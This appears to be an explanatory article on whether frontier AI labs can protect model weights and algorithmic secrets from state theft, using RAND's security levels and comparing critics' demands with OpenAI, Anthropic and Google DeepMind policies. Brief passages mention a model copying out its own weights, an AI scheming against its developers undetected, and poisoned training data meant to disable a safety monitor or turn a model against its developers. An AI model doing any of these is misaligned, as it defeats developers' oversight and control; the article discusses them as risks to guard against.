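# Are frontier AI labs secure enough for AGI by 2027–2030?

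## What has to be protected, from whom, and RAND's five security levels

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the unpublished methods behind them, from theft. Theft is first a commercial problem for the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because a rival with a stolen copy avoids the cost of development. It also becomes a national security problem if the models approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some of these companies expect to reach AGI within a few years, but critics argued in 2025 that they were not on course to protect it from a state determined to steal it.

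Much of that argument uses terms from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and described a security level for each class, meaning the defences that would probably stop it. RAND did not set a date by which a lab must reach any level. The critics combine RAND's scale with a forecast about AI to claim that AGI in 2027 or 2030 calls for a particular level.

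### Weights, secrets and what a thief gains

Developers train a neural network by adjusting an enormous list of numbers until the network gives good answers. The finished list is the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's estimated training cost would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. To run stolen weights, a thief needs chips and the model's architecture,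 meaning the layout of the network, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The other reason was that weights are easier to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block, and few people need to read the whole file to do their jobs.

A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A lab that sells access over the internet can monitor customers' requests and cut off anyone who asks for something dangerous, but it can't monitor a stolen model running on other machines. The lab may also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) removes the refusals.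 Nevo drew that lesson from the leak of Llama, which one recipient posted online in 2023, when Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked. In 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's clients leaked a Mistral model. The two leaks show that nobody can recall a model after it has spread, but they are poor evidence of how well a lab can defend weights it is trying to protect, because neither company had guarded its model closely.

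Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, raised the objection that a stolen model goes out of date when the next generation arrives. Nevo agreed for economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of progress. He disagreed for misuse, because if a model can help someone kill a great many people, the release of a better model a few months later does not make the stolen one safer.

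A lab has to guard both its weights and its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These secrets can include a new network design, a recipe for cleaning training data or a trick that makes a model run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report with its own scale for protecting secrets, compared the two kinds of loss. A thief who steals weights has a working model at once, while one who steals secrets can build better models, generation after generation, given the chips, data and engineers to do so.

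Exfiltration means moving weights or secrets out of the systems that are supposed to hold them. An outside hacker can do it, and so can an insider, which here means anyone with legitimate access to the systems of a lab or its suppliers. That includes an employee under duress or one whose account an attacker has taken over. A model with enough access could in principle copy out its own weights.

### Why automated AI research raises the stakes

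Someone who steals a chatbot gets what its customers get, without the restrictions. But if the model can do most of the work of developing its own successor, known in the field as automated AI research, the thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow and set them to work on the next model. This weakens the contrast that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew between weights and secrets, because the weights themselves can then be used to build better systems. A single theft could let a rival close a lab's lead of a year or two.

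How much the thief gains still depends on hardware. An automated researcher would make up for a shortage of human researchers, but experiments and large training runs need data centres, which a criminal gang doesn't have. A government with a large computing industry could make far fuller use of the stolen model. This is one reason the argument about AGI is mostly about states. The argument also depends on the still unconfirmed premise that AI systems can take over research so completely that human staff and their judgement stop being the bottleneck.

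The labs' own statements suggest that this stage is close. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that, if the trend held, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The first is a company's goal and the second a conditional extrapolation, so neither is a forecast of AGI. Critics nevertheless measure the labs' security against these dates, because they think a company that announces such a target should prepare for meeting it.

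### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out what a lab would have to defend against. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were government security officials, security industry specialists, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two insider-threat experts. From these interviews and the published literature, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most had a documented precedent in a real attack. For a few, RAND relied on several experts who vouched for attacks that had never become public, or on a majority view that a new technique was likely to work.

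The list begins with familiar methods, such as guessed passwords, unpatched software and deceptive emails, but also includes bribery, extortion and sending a trained agent to apply for a job. Some of the cheap methods are surprisingly powerful. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The expensive methods include side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secret data from a machine's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. The most extreme method is the military seizure of a data centre.

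Attackers can also come in through a supplier. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo described the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers broke into a company that makes network-management software and tampered with the system that assembled its products, so the company's programmers saw nothing wrong in their own code. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised update. The attackers then singled out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had access for roughly 14 months before anyone noticed.

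RAND next asked the experts to score each vector, for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, so the overall risk is higher for a lab that faces many attempts. The experts judged eight of the vectors probably infeasible for the three weaker classes and probably feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight, and strength elsewhere does not make up for it, since even excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician.

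The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and RAND gave reasons to suspect that its scores for the strong ones were too low. Several national security officials said the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know about. Published estimates of attack costs can also be misleading, because a state that has already paid to develop a technique can reuse it against another target for little money.

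### The five attacker classes and the five levels

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation, not an organisation, by its staff, duration, budget, and starting access or infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full. The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe systems that should withstand those operations. The figures in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation, and the measures are a small sample from RAND's lists.

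| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but far more access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme |
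| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; safeguards equal to those for top-secret intelligence |

RAND placed each defence at the level matching the weakest class of attacker that could plausibly use the attack vector it guards against. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything required at SL1 and SL2. Experts adjusted the initial lists of defences over several rounds, partly to build in redundancy. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a strong attacker will get through some of them. One reason is that attackers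 may have zero-days, which are software flaws that they know about and the software's maker does not. Three layers may hold against a gang with one or two zero-days, but a state may have dozens.

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice carried out without gaps. The levels address insiders only from SL3, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a lab at SL2. Nevo illustrated the risk to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights and that the head of the lab is 98 per cent sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over one third, so a leak is more likely than not. The result depends on the 98 per cent, which Nevo chose for illustration, but it shows why the number of people with access matters so much. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far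 to cut that number. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would ease the conflict.

At SL4, a lab builds limits into hardware at the critical points instead of relying on software alone. A cap on how fast data can leave the machines is meant to slow theft of the weights, which are very large. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out. Some of the experts thought the cap would be extremely useful and cause legitimate users little disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and badly disruptive. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, drew overwhelming support as the next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not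 yet ready for production use.

### The step from SL4 to SL5

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, and the same intelligence service can carry out either kind. They differ in how high a priority the target is for the state. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the most capable states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. Each top-priority operation may use ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as a standard one, along with techniques years ahead of anything publicly known. An SL4 system should stop most standard operations.

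A lab at SL4 should therefore expect to lose its weights to a leading state that makes the theft a top priority. This is an inference from RAND's definitions, with no probability attached, but it is reasonable because such an attacker has resources far beyond those that SL4 defences are meant to withstand. The risk to a lab then depends on whether a government would use one of its few top-priority operations to steal an AI model. It might not do so for a better chatbot, but the case would be much stronger for a model that can automate AI research.

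Experts disagree widely about what would stop such an operation. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Nevo thought the evidence clearly ruled out the most optimistic view he had heard, that ordinary industry practice is enough. He also thought the most pessimistic experts overstated their case, because states are known to have sought some information and failed to get it. RAND's wording reflects this doubt. It says systems at the four lower levels "can likely" thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

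In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable because off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. Labs would need new hardware that lets a model serve customers without exposing its weights, and probably help from national security agencies. Some of this work could take years.

### What the levels leave open

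RAND's security levels describe roughly what it would take to stop a given attacker, but they do not specify who needs that protection. RAND wrote that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", and the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab, a government or a critic has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous or valuable enough to justify the effort. If the developer has already released the model to the public, guarding a copy achieves nothing.

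RAND warned that if AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years, sufficient security will require investments, starting immediately, "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". The warning doesn't specify a security level or a year, and a reader who expects slow progress can accept it without concluding that any lab is behind. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next. But it advises labs that expect rapid progress, and so have to climb several levels within a few years, to identify the higher-level measures that take longest to implement and begin them alongside the basic ones.

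## The critics' case that labs are not preparing to defend AGI from states

RAND advised labs to start early on the security measures that take longest. Critics say the labs predicting AGI within a few years are not doing this, and will therefore build AGI before they can stop a leading state from stealing it.

In February 2024, before RAND published its full report, a former member of Anthropic's security team told a conference that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights. In 2022 the team had been just him and one colleague, both part-time, and by the time of the talk it had a few dozen people. He guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5, because he expected the most capable states to make the top AI companies a priority. He thought commercial incentives would get labs to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but no further. He still considered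 security one of the more solvable problems in AI safety, because it doesn't depend on new fundamental science.

By 2025 the argument had become more specific. Several writers named the RAND level they wanted and the stage of AI development at which a lab should have it. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Leading labs expect to build AGI, or at least AI that automates their own research, within a few years.
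2. Such a system is valuable enough for a leading state to spend a top-priority operation on stealing it.
3. Security that could stop an operation of that kind takes years to prepare.
4. The labs' published plans stop short of it.
5. A lab that cannot prevent the theft will lose its lead, or lose the freedom to slow down for the sake of safety.

No critic sets the argument out in exactly this form, and the steps do not all have the same support.

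### How soon, and how much a state would want it

The critics base their timelines partly on the labs' own statements. Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave his median forecasts in *What's the short timeline plan?* He expected an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI lab by 2027, and between 10,000 and a million automated researchers at AI companies by 2028. He relied on the pace of recent progress and on the companies' statements, which he took seriously despite their having some incentive to exaggerate. He asked sceptics only to give the scenario more than a 10 per cent chance, which he thought was reason enough to have a plan.

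Anthropic made the most definite forecast of any lab. Greenblatt (2025), the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that works on risks from AI systems acting against their developers, noted that the company had more or less officially predicted powerful AI by early 2027. He thought the prediction unlikely to come true. He is also a persistent critic of lab security, so it is possible to doubt the labs' dates and still think the labs are badly prepared. But the dates affect how much is at stake. If AGI is fifteen years away, a lab that predicted 2027 and made no preparations was inconsistent, but it still has time to catch up.

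It is harder to establish that a government would use one of its few top-priority operations on an AI lab, because intelligence services don't publish their target lists. States have gone to great lengths to reach other targets. China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion, by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts and past relationships. The US government had strong reasons to guard both. But neither theft shows how highly a government that doubts the talk of AGI would rank an AI lab as a target. It might also rank a lab lower if it could get most of the benefit with less effort, for instance by hiring the lab's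 engineers.

A state's priorities matter more for the choice between SL4 and SL5 than for the claim that labs are exposed. If most labs were still below SL4 in 2025, as the critics believed, a leading state could probably succeed with a standard operation rather than a top-priority one. The demand for SL5 assumes that the state would mount a top-priority operation if the standard one failed.

### Why the work has to start early

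Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Why Security Comes First* that security is more urgent than safety, though he wanted labs to pursue both and disliked the idea of leaving safety until later. He pointed out that some safety work can wait for better AI, because a reasonably safe system could help make its successor safer, for example by improving how developers train it. Some security work has to start sooner, because secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations.

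*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by a colleague of Hobbhahn's, explains why software can take years too. At SL5, RAND wants a lab to use only programs it has written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. Researchers at a frontier lab probably depend on a very long list of outside packages, many maintained by independent programmers in their spare time. A lab could write its own replacements, but flaws tend to last longer in software with few users, because fewer people come across them. The engineers hired to write the replacements would also be new insiders, any of whom could plant a flaw deliberately. The rest of the staff would then have to change how they work. If a security team switched on an SL5 system all at once, researchers who could no longer do their jobs would flood the team with requests for exceptions. The post estimates that frontier labs are at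 least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5.

None of the critics presented an engineering schedule, and their estimates of how long the work would take vary. The speaker at the 2024 conference cited a suggestion by RAND that the necessary research might take as long as five years, but said he could not judge the figure. Another critic, who reviewed the labs' safety policies in 2025, had the impression from conversations with security specialists that doing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. A lab that began in mid-2025 would finish in mid-2027 if the work took two years, before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, but not until mid-2030 if it took five.

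AI might also shorten the work. Hobbhahn suggested giving a lab's security team each new model about three months before release, so the team could use it to find and fix weaknesses. The 2025 reviewer expected AI to greatly speed up some kinds of security work before a lab needed SL5, and therefore recommended that labs start with tasks that AI will not accelerate much and tasks that make later work easier to automate.

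### What the labs had promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that ties security and other safeguards to the capabilities its models reach. The reviewer concluded that these policies offered only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. That describes Google DeepMind's policy well. Its recommended levels went up to roughly SL4, for the stage at which humans do almost none of the AI research. The other two policies needed more interpretation. OpenAI had described one security standard, which the reviewer read as SL2 or slightly better, and had left a stricter one for later.

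Anthropic may be an exception to the claim that plans stop at SL4. It said a future standard would protect weights from theft by "state-level adversaries", which could cover states' top-priority operations. But it had not specified the measures, and the reviewer did not find the promise credible without a plan. All three companies also kept the option of doing less if competitors did not match them.

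The reviewer wanted labs to prepare for SL5 so that they could switch it on quickly once a model needed it. The reviewer did not ask them to adopt it immediately, reasoning that current models did not yet need it and that a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. Labs should also say publicly what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fell short of it. In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make SL5 available as an option within three years, said that the field was not on track to have that option.

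Labs can also revise a commitment as the time to meet it approaches. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* objects to Anthropic's 2025 change to ASL-3, its set of safeguards for more dangerous models. About a week before announcing that the safeguards were in place, the company narrowed the security requirement so that they no longer had to stop theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was unsure, because the company had not explained which systems it meant and outsiders could not tell how many employees had access to them. The exception matters on RAND's scale, where protection against insiders begins at SL3.

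In 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* collected reactions from a group of research fellows, who wrote that when RAND's report came out, the company should have known the old policy would fail. Mahajan already thought SL5 would be very hard to reach, but had not understood how hard SL4 was until reading that report. These reactions support the critics' view that labs were not on course. They also suggest that a company could not have met some of the targets in the time available, however seriously it took them.

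Published policies are indirect evidence of what a lab is doing. A lab may be preparing stronger defences than it describes, since details would help an attacker. It may also fail to do what its policy says. The critics can show that labs had not publicly committed to a credible path to SL5, but the labs may still have been working on one.

### How theft could take away the time for caution

The final step of the argument is that weak security also undermines safety. A lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend several months testing a dangerous model, or using it for safety research, and still be first. If the rival steals the weights, the lab loses that lead and must either do the safety work and let the rival overtake it, or keep going without doing the work. Hobbhahn added that a lab's precautions count for much less once somebody else is running the model, because a thief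 doesn't have to adopt them.

This assumes that the lab has a lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed many observers in early 2025 with models close to the American frontier, some concluded that the US-China gap had narrowed. Greenblatt replied in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that he had never counted on a large gap if AGI came soon, because he already expected China to steal American models and algorithmic secrets. If Chinese companies moved ahead and kept their models private, he expected the United States to steal from them.

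A reader of Hobbhahn's post drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, which was that good security can keep a lab from losing its lead overnight but cannot lengthen a short lead. DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 only nine weeks after o1 appeared, probably without stealing any weights. If rivals can follow that quickly by their own efforts, even a lab with perfect security has only about nine weeks in which to be careful. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* came to a similar view, though it allowed for a longer lead. Even if the leading lab could withstand every attempt at theft, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones would very likely build AGI within a year of it, provided that AGI came soon and no company held a crucial secret. It argued that only strong intervention by the US government or a crippling world war would stop the technology from spreading.

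The lab also has to use its lead for safety. Hobbhahn deliberately planned for a company that would accept no more than three months' delay, and such a company would gain little safety from being a year ahead. Protecting the lead could also intensify the race, according to *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, it will soon have AGI too. Secure weights make winning more valuable and losing worse, so both states have more reason to hurry. This incentive is plausible, but the post did not estimate its size, and it has to be weighed against the pressure on a lab that knows a thief has caught up with it.

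### Where the critics disagree

Hobbhahn set two minimum conditions for the point at which an AI can replace a top researcher. First, the AI that first greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully, that is, working against its developers in a way they can neither detect nor stop. Second, the developer's weights and algorithmic secrets must be secure, which he took to mean SL4 or higher. He thought nobody was likely to implement all of SL5 within two to three years, so labs would have to triage and start early on measures that take years to develop and do not yet feel urgent.

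One reader objected that the world might avoid catastrophe without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn accepted the point and weakened his claim that missing one of his conditions would bring catastrophe. He now said it would push the risk well above what he thought humanity should accept.

In a reply to the post, Asher Brass made the opposite complaint, that anything below SL5 asked for too little. He pointed out that SL4 still leaves weights open to an OC5 attacker, yet Hobbhahn's plan, like many others, depended partly on the United States keeping its lead. Brass agreed that companies almost certainly could not reach SL5 on their own in two to three years, but he thought people should then look for other ways to reach it, such as heavy government investment or an international project that the competing states would join. He doubted that labs could rely on their own AI models to strengthen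 their defences, because he saw them using the models too little for that purpose. If none of these worked, the plan would have to succeed even after the weights had been stolen.

Brass has the stronger argument here, because a plan that requires a lead over a top cyber power cannot rely on defences which that power can defeat. SL4 would still be worth having. As *Implications of the AI Security Gap* observed, a government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so reducing the number of successful thieves would probably slow the model's spread.

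The most precise demand for SL5 appeared in a comment on the internet forum LessWrong after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The commenter wanted SL5 for weights once AI makes AI research ten times faster. To meet that standard, a lab would need an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights secure for two years against one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations. That allows a theft risk of roughly 5 to 11 per cent a year, if the risk is constant. Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no set of measures could protect a file in use even that well, and that labs would never accept the isolation RAND describes.

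| Critic | Security wanted | By what stage | What to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | SL4 or higher | AI can replace a top researcher | Weights and secrets together |
| Brass | SL5 | The same stage | Training data as well as weights |
| Reviewer of the labs' policies | SL5, ready to switch on in advance | AI makes a lab's employees ten times faster | Mainly weights |
| LessWrong commenter | SL5 | AI makes AI research ten times faster | Weights, then secrets and internal use soon after |

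The last two stages in the table sound alike but may be far apart in time. AI could make a lab's employees ten times faster without making progress ten times faster, because experiments also need computing power. The reviewer estimated that such a speed-up in labour would multiply overall progress by only about three. The LessWrong commenter conceded that the phrase was ambiguous. If only labour sped up and other bottlenecks remained, the commenter said, full protection against states might not be the most important thing, but the commenter still wanted SL5. A lab that waited for progress to become ten times faster would have longer to prepare, but its weights would be very valuable before then.

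The critics also disagree about whether weights or secrets need protection first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that secrets need AGI-level security years before weights do. He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, and the weights of an AGI did not yet exist. But the labs were already developing the methods to build one, and a rival that stole those methods could train its own. The LessWrong commenter put weights first, with secrets to follow quickly, but gave no reason for that order. The disagreement affects what a lab should spend money on now only if it can't afford to protect both. The critics of 2025 also had no agreed measure for the protection of secrets, since RAND did not publish its scale for securing secrets until 2026.

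A state could try to sabotage a lab's models as well as steal them. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an SL5 lab can restrict what leaves its isolated network much more tightly than what enters it, because most experiments produce small results but training needs large amounts of outside data. An attacker could hide something in that data to disable the AI system a lab uses to monitor a more powerful model, or to turn a well-behaved model against its developers. The paper expects states to be less interested in sabotage than in theft, but argues that sabotage would be so much easier against a reasonably secure lab that people worried about AI systems going out of control should give it more attention.

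## The labs' case for security that rises with capability

The labs reply to critics that security should become stricter as models become more dangerous. Under its safety framework, a lab tests new models for particular abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, the lab adds safeguards, including stronger protection for the weights. Google DeepMind (2025) described the aim as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. On this view, a lab has no reason yet to run its models at SL5, because stealing a current model would do limited harm and the strictest security would be very expensive.

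The labs don't claim that ordinary commercial security is enough. *Frontier Model Security*, an early Anthropic post, called for protecting frontier models far beyond standard practice for other commercial technologies. Much of the labs' disagreement with their critics is about timing. The critics want the strongest defences ready before a model needs them, while the labs plan to add defences as their tests show a need.

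### Why a lab might wait

Strict security costs money and slows research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that automated monitoring of the company's models for dangerous behaviour used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. SL5 would require much more than monitoring, and even the 2025 reviewer who wanted labs to prepare for it did not ask them to adopt it yet.

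Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed published reasoning about how much security a given model needs. It considers who would benefit from a stolen model and whether they could steal it. For example, a model that helps people make biological weapons would probably help groups with low or medium resources the most. Google DeepMind thinks those groups are unlikely to be able to carry out a theft with the skill of an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate, so it recommends defences somewhat stronger than SL2 for such a model. It accepts that a state might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft.

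This reasoning has a gap, because whoever steals a model may not be the one who uses it. A crime syndicate that has no use for a biological weapon could still steal the model and sell it to someone who does. A state would have more reason to keep its copy secret, but could lose it to another thief. Google DeepMind's argument works best for models that would be dangerous only if the thief used them.

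A lab that waits can also choose its defences with better information. Google DeepMind expects the measures needed for each security level to change a good deal as research advances. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the two labs are right, some of the money a lab spent on meeting SL5 in 2025 would be wasted, because those defences would be out of date by the time it needed them.

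But some defences take longer to build than a lab may have. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific security measures only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. That could work for software that engineers can install in a few weeks, but it would be too late for defences such as a shielded building or a new chip feature. The company tries to gain time with "alert thresholds", lower marks meant to warn it that a model is getting close.

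OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how little warning a lab can get. In February it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger categories in its framework. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the higher category, "Critical", for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results. The move from High to a possible Critical took about six months, whereas the critics estimated that building SL5 would take about two to five years.

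OpenAI also stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, so crossing a threshold had consequences. This is good evidence that a lab can tighten some controls quickly, but much weaker evidence about defences that take years to build.

Tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to determine with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A lab that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold must risk adding expensive security either too early or too late.

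### Anthropic's promise to stop states

The critics attacked the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and organised those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These are separate from RAND's levels, so a lab that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3.

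Anthropic said the ASL-3 Security Standard should make its weights "highly protected" against most attackers. It counted the following as attackers the standard should stop:

- activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees, with exceptions
- state programmes that use broad methods against many targets

ASL-3 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that could build new attacks from zero-days. It therefore did not cover even a standard operation by a leading state (OC4) aimed at Anthropic.

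On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened its security standard's exclusion for insiders, a change Greenblatt objected to. The company had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The standard might therefore no longer cover a skilled employee who acted for personal profit without a state's involvement.

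ASL-3 security focused on non-state attackers because of what triggered the standard. One trigger was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. States with weapons programmes were a smaller part of that problem, so Anthropic could defend a standard that did not stop them.

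Anthropic promised stronger security for models that would matter to states. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would require at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, the still unspecified protection against "state-level adversaries" that the critics had doubted. Anthropic also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. An Anthropic safety researcher had earlier described ASL-4 as protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, a level close to SL4. If that description is right, the promise never covered states' top-priority operations.

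In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of the policy, which separated the safeguards the company would pursue by itself from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic said it might be unable to meet the higher ASL requirements alone, and cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states was not yet possible without help from national security agencies. It also thought governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer had to achieve protection from state-level theft before continuing to more capable models.

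RAND's judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for withdrawing a promise of about SL4, if that is what ASL-4 meant. Anthropic could reply that the old promise was worth little because Anthropic had never specified the measures or shown that it could carry them out. The changes it has listed for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which it adopted between April and May 2026, do not restore the promise.

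Anthropic now puts its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which gives a target date for each goal. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) set two large security goals. By 1 January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements to the systems that protect its weights and training. It withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

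The roadmap ties security to capability more loosely than the 2025 policy did. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The 2025 policy would have required protection against state-level theft for a model that dramatically sped up AI development. Now Anthropic expects to have completed most of its roadmap goals by early 2027, though its broadest security goal is due in July 2027. It hopes to keep present models highly protected against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

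Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic calls the items on the roadmap public goals, not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it fell short, and it keeps a public log of changes and delays. Outsiders can use the log to check whether the company finished a project on time, but not to find out which attackers the project would stop.

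### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly, so its framework is the easiest to compare with the critics' demands. The second version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), published in February 2025, was the first to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability. The critics described those recommendations as ranging from SL2 to SL4. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the same maximum but raises the minimum.

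The lowest level is now "Security Level 2+". It applies to models that could cause severe harm by helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, or by manipulating people on a large scale. It extends RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team devoted to insider risk, and tests by specialists who imitate advanced hackers. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement on the earlier standard. The measures against insiders bring the new level part of the way from SL2 to SL3.

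Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has already been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A thief with such a model could develop more powerful ones sooner, and the effects might last a long time. The company decided against a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a lab's working methods, so a thief who took only one set of weights would get less of the benefit. This is a reasonable argument against SL4 for weights alone, but it also means that the surrounding software and know-how are more important to protect.

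The trigger for SL3 is an acceleration that has already happened, so a lab that waited for clear proof would already have used the model for some time without SL3. The alert thresholds should reduce this problem, and Google DeepMind says it can use evidence about its own research speed to judge how close a model is to the trigger.

Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, for roughly the team's total cost. Someone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could quickly build systems far more capable than those covered by the other thresholds, which Google DeepMind warns could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence. At this stage, the company accepts security measures that would substantially slow innovation, provided the whole frontier AI industry adopts them.

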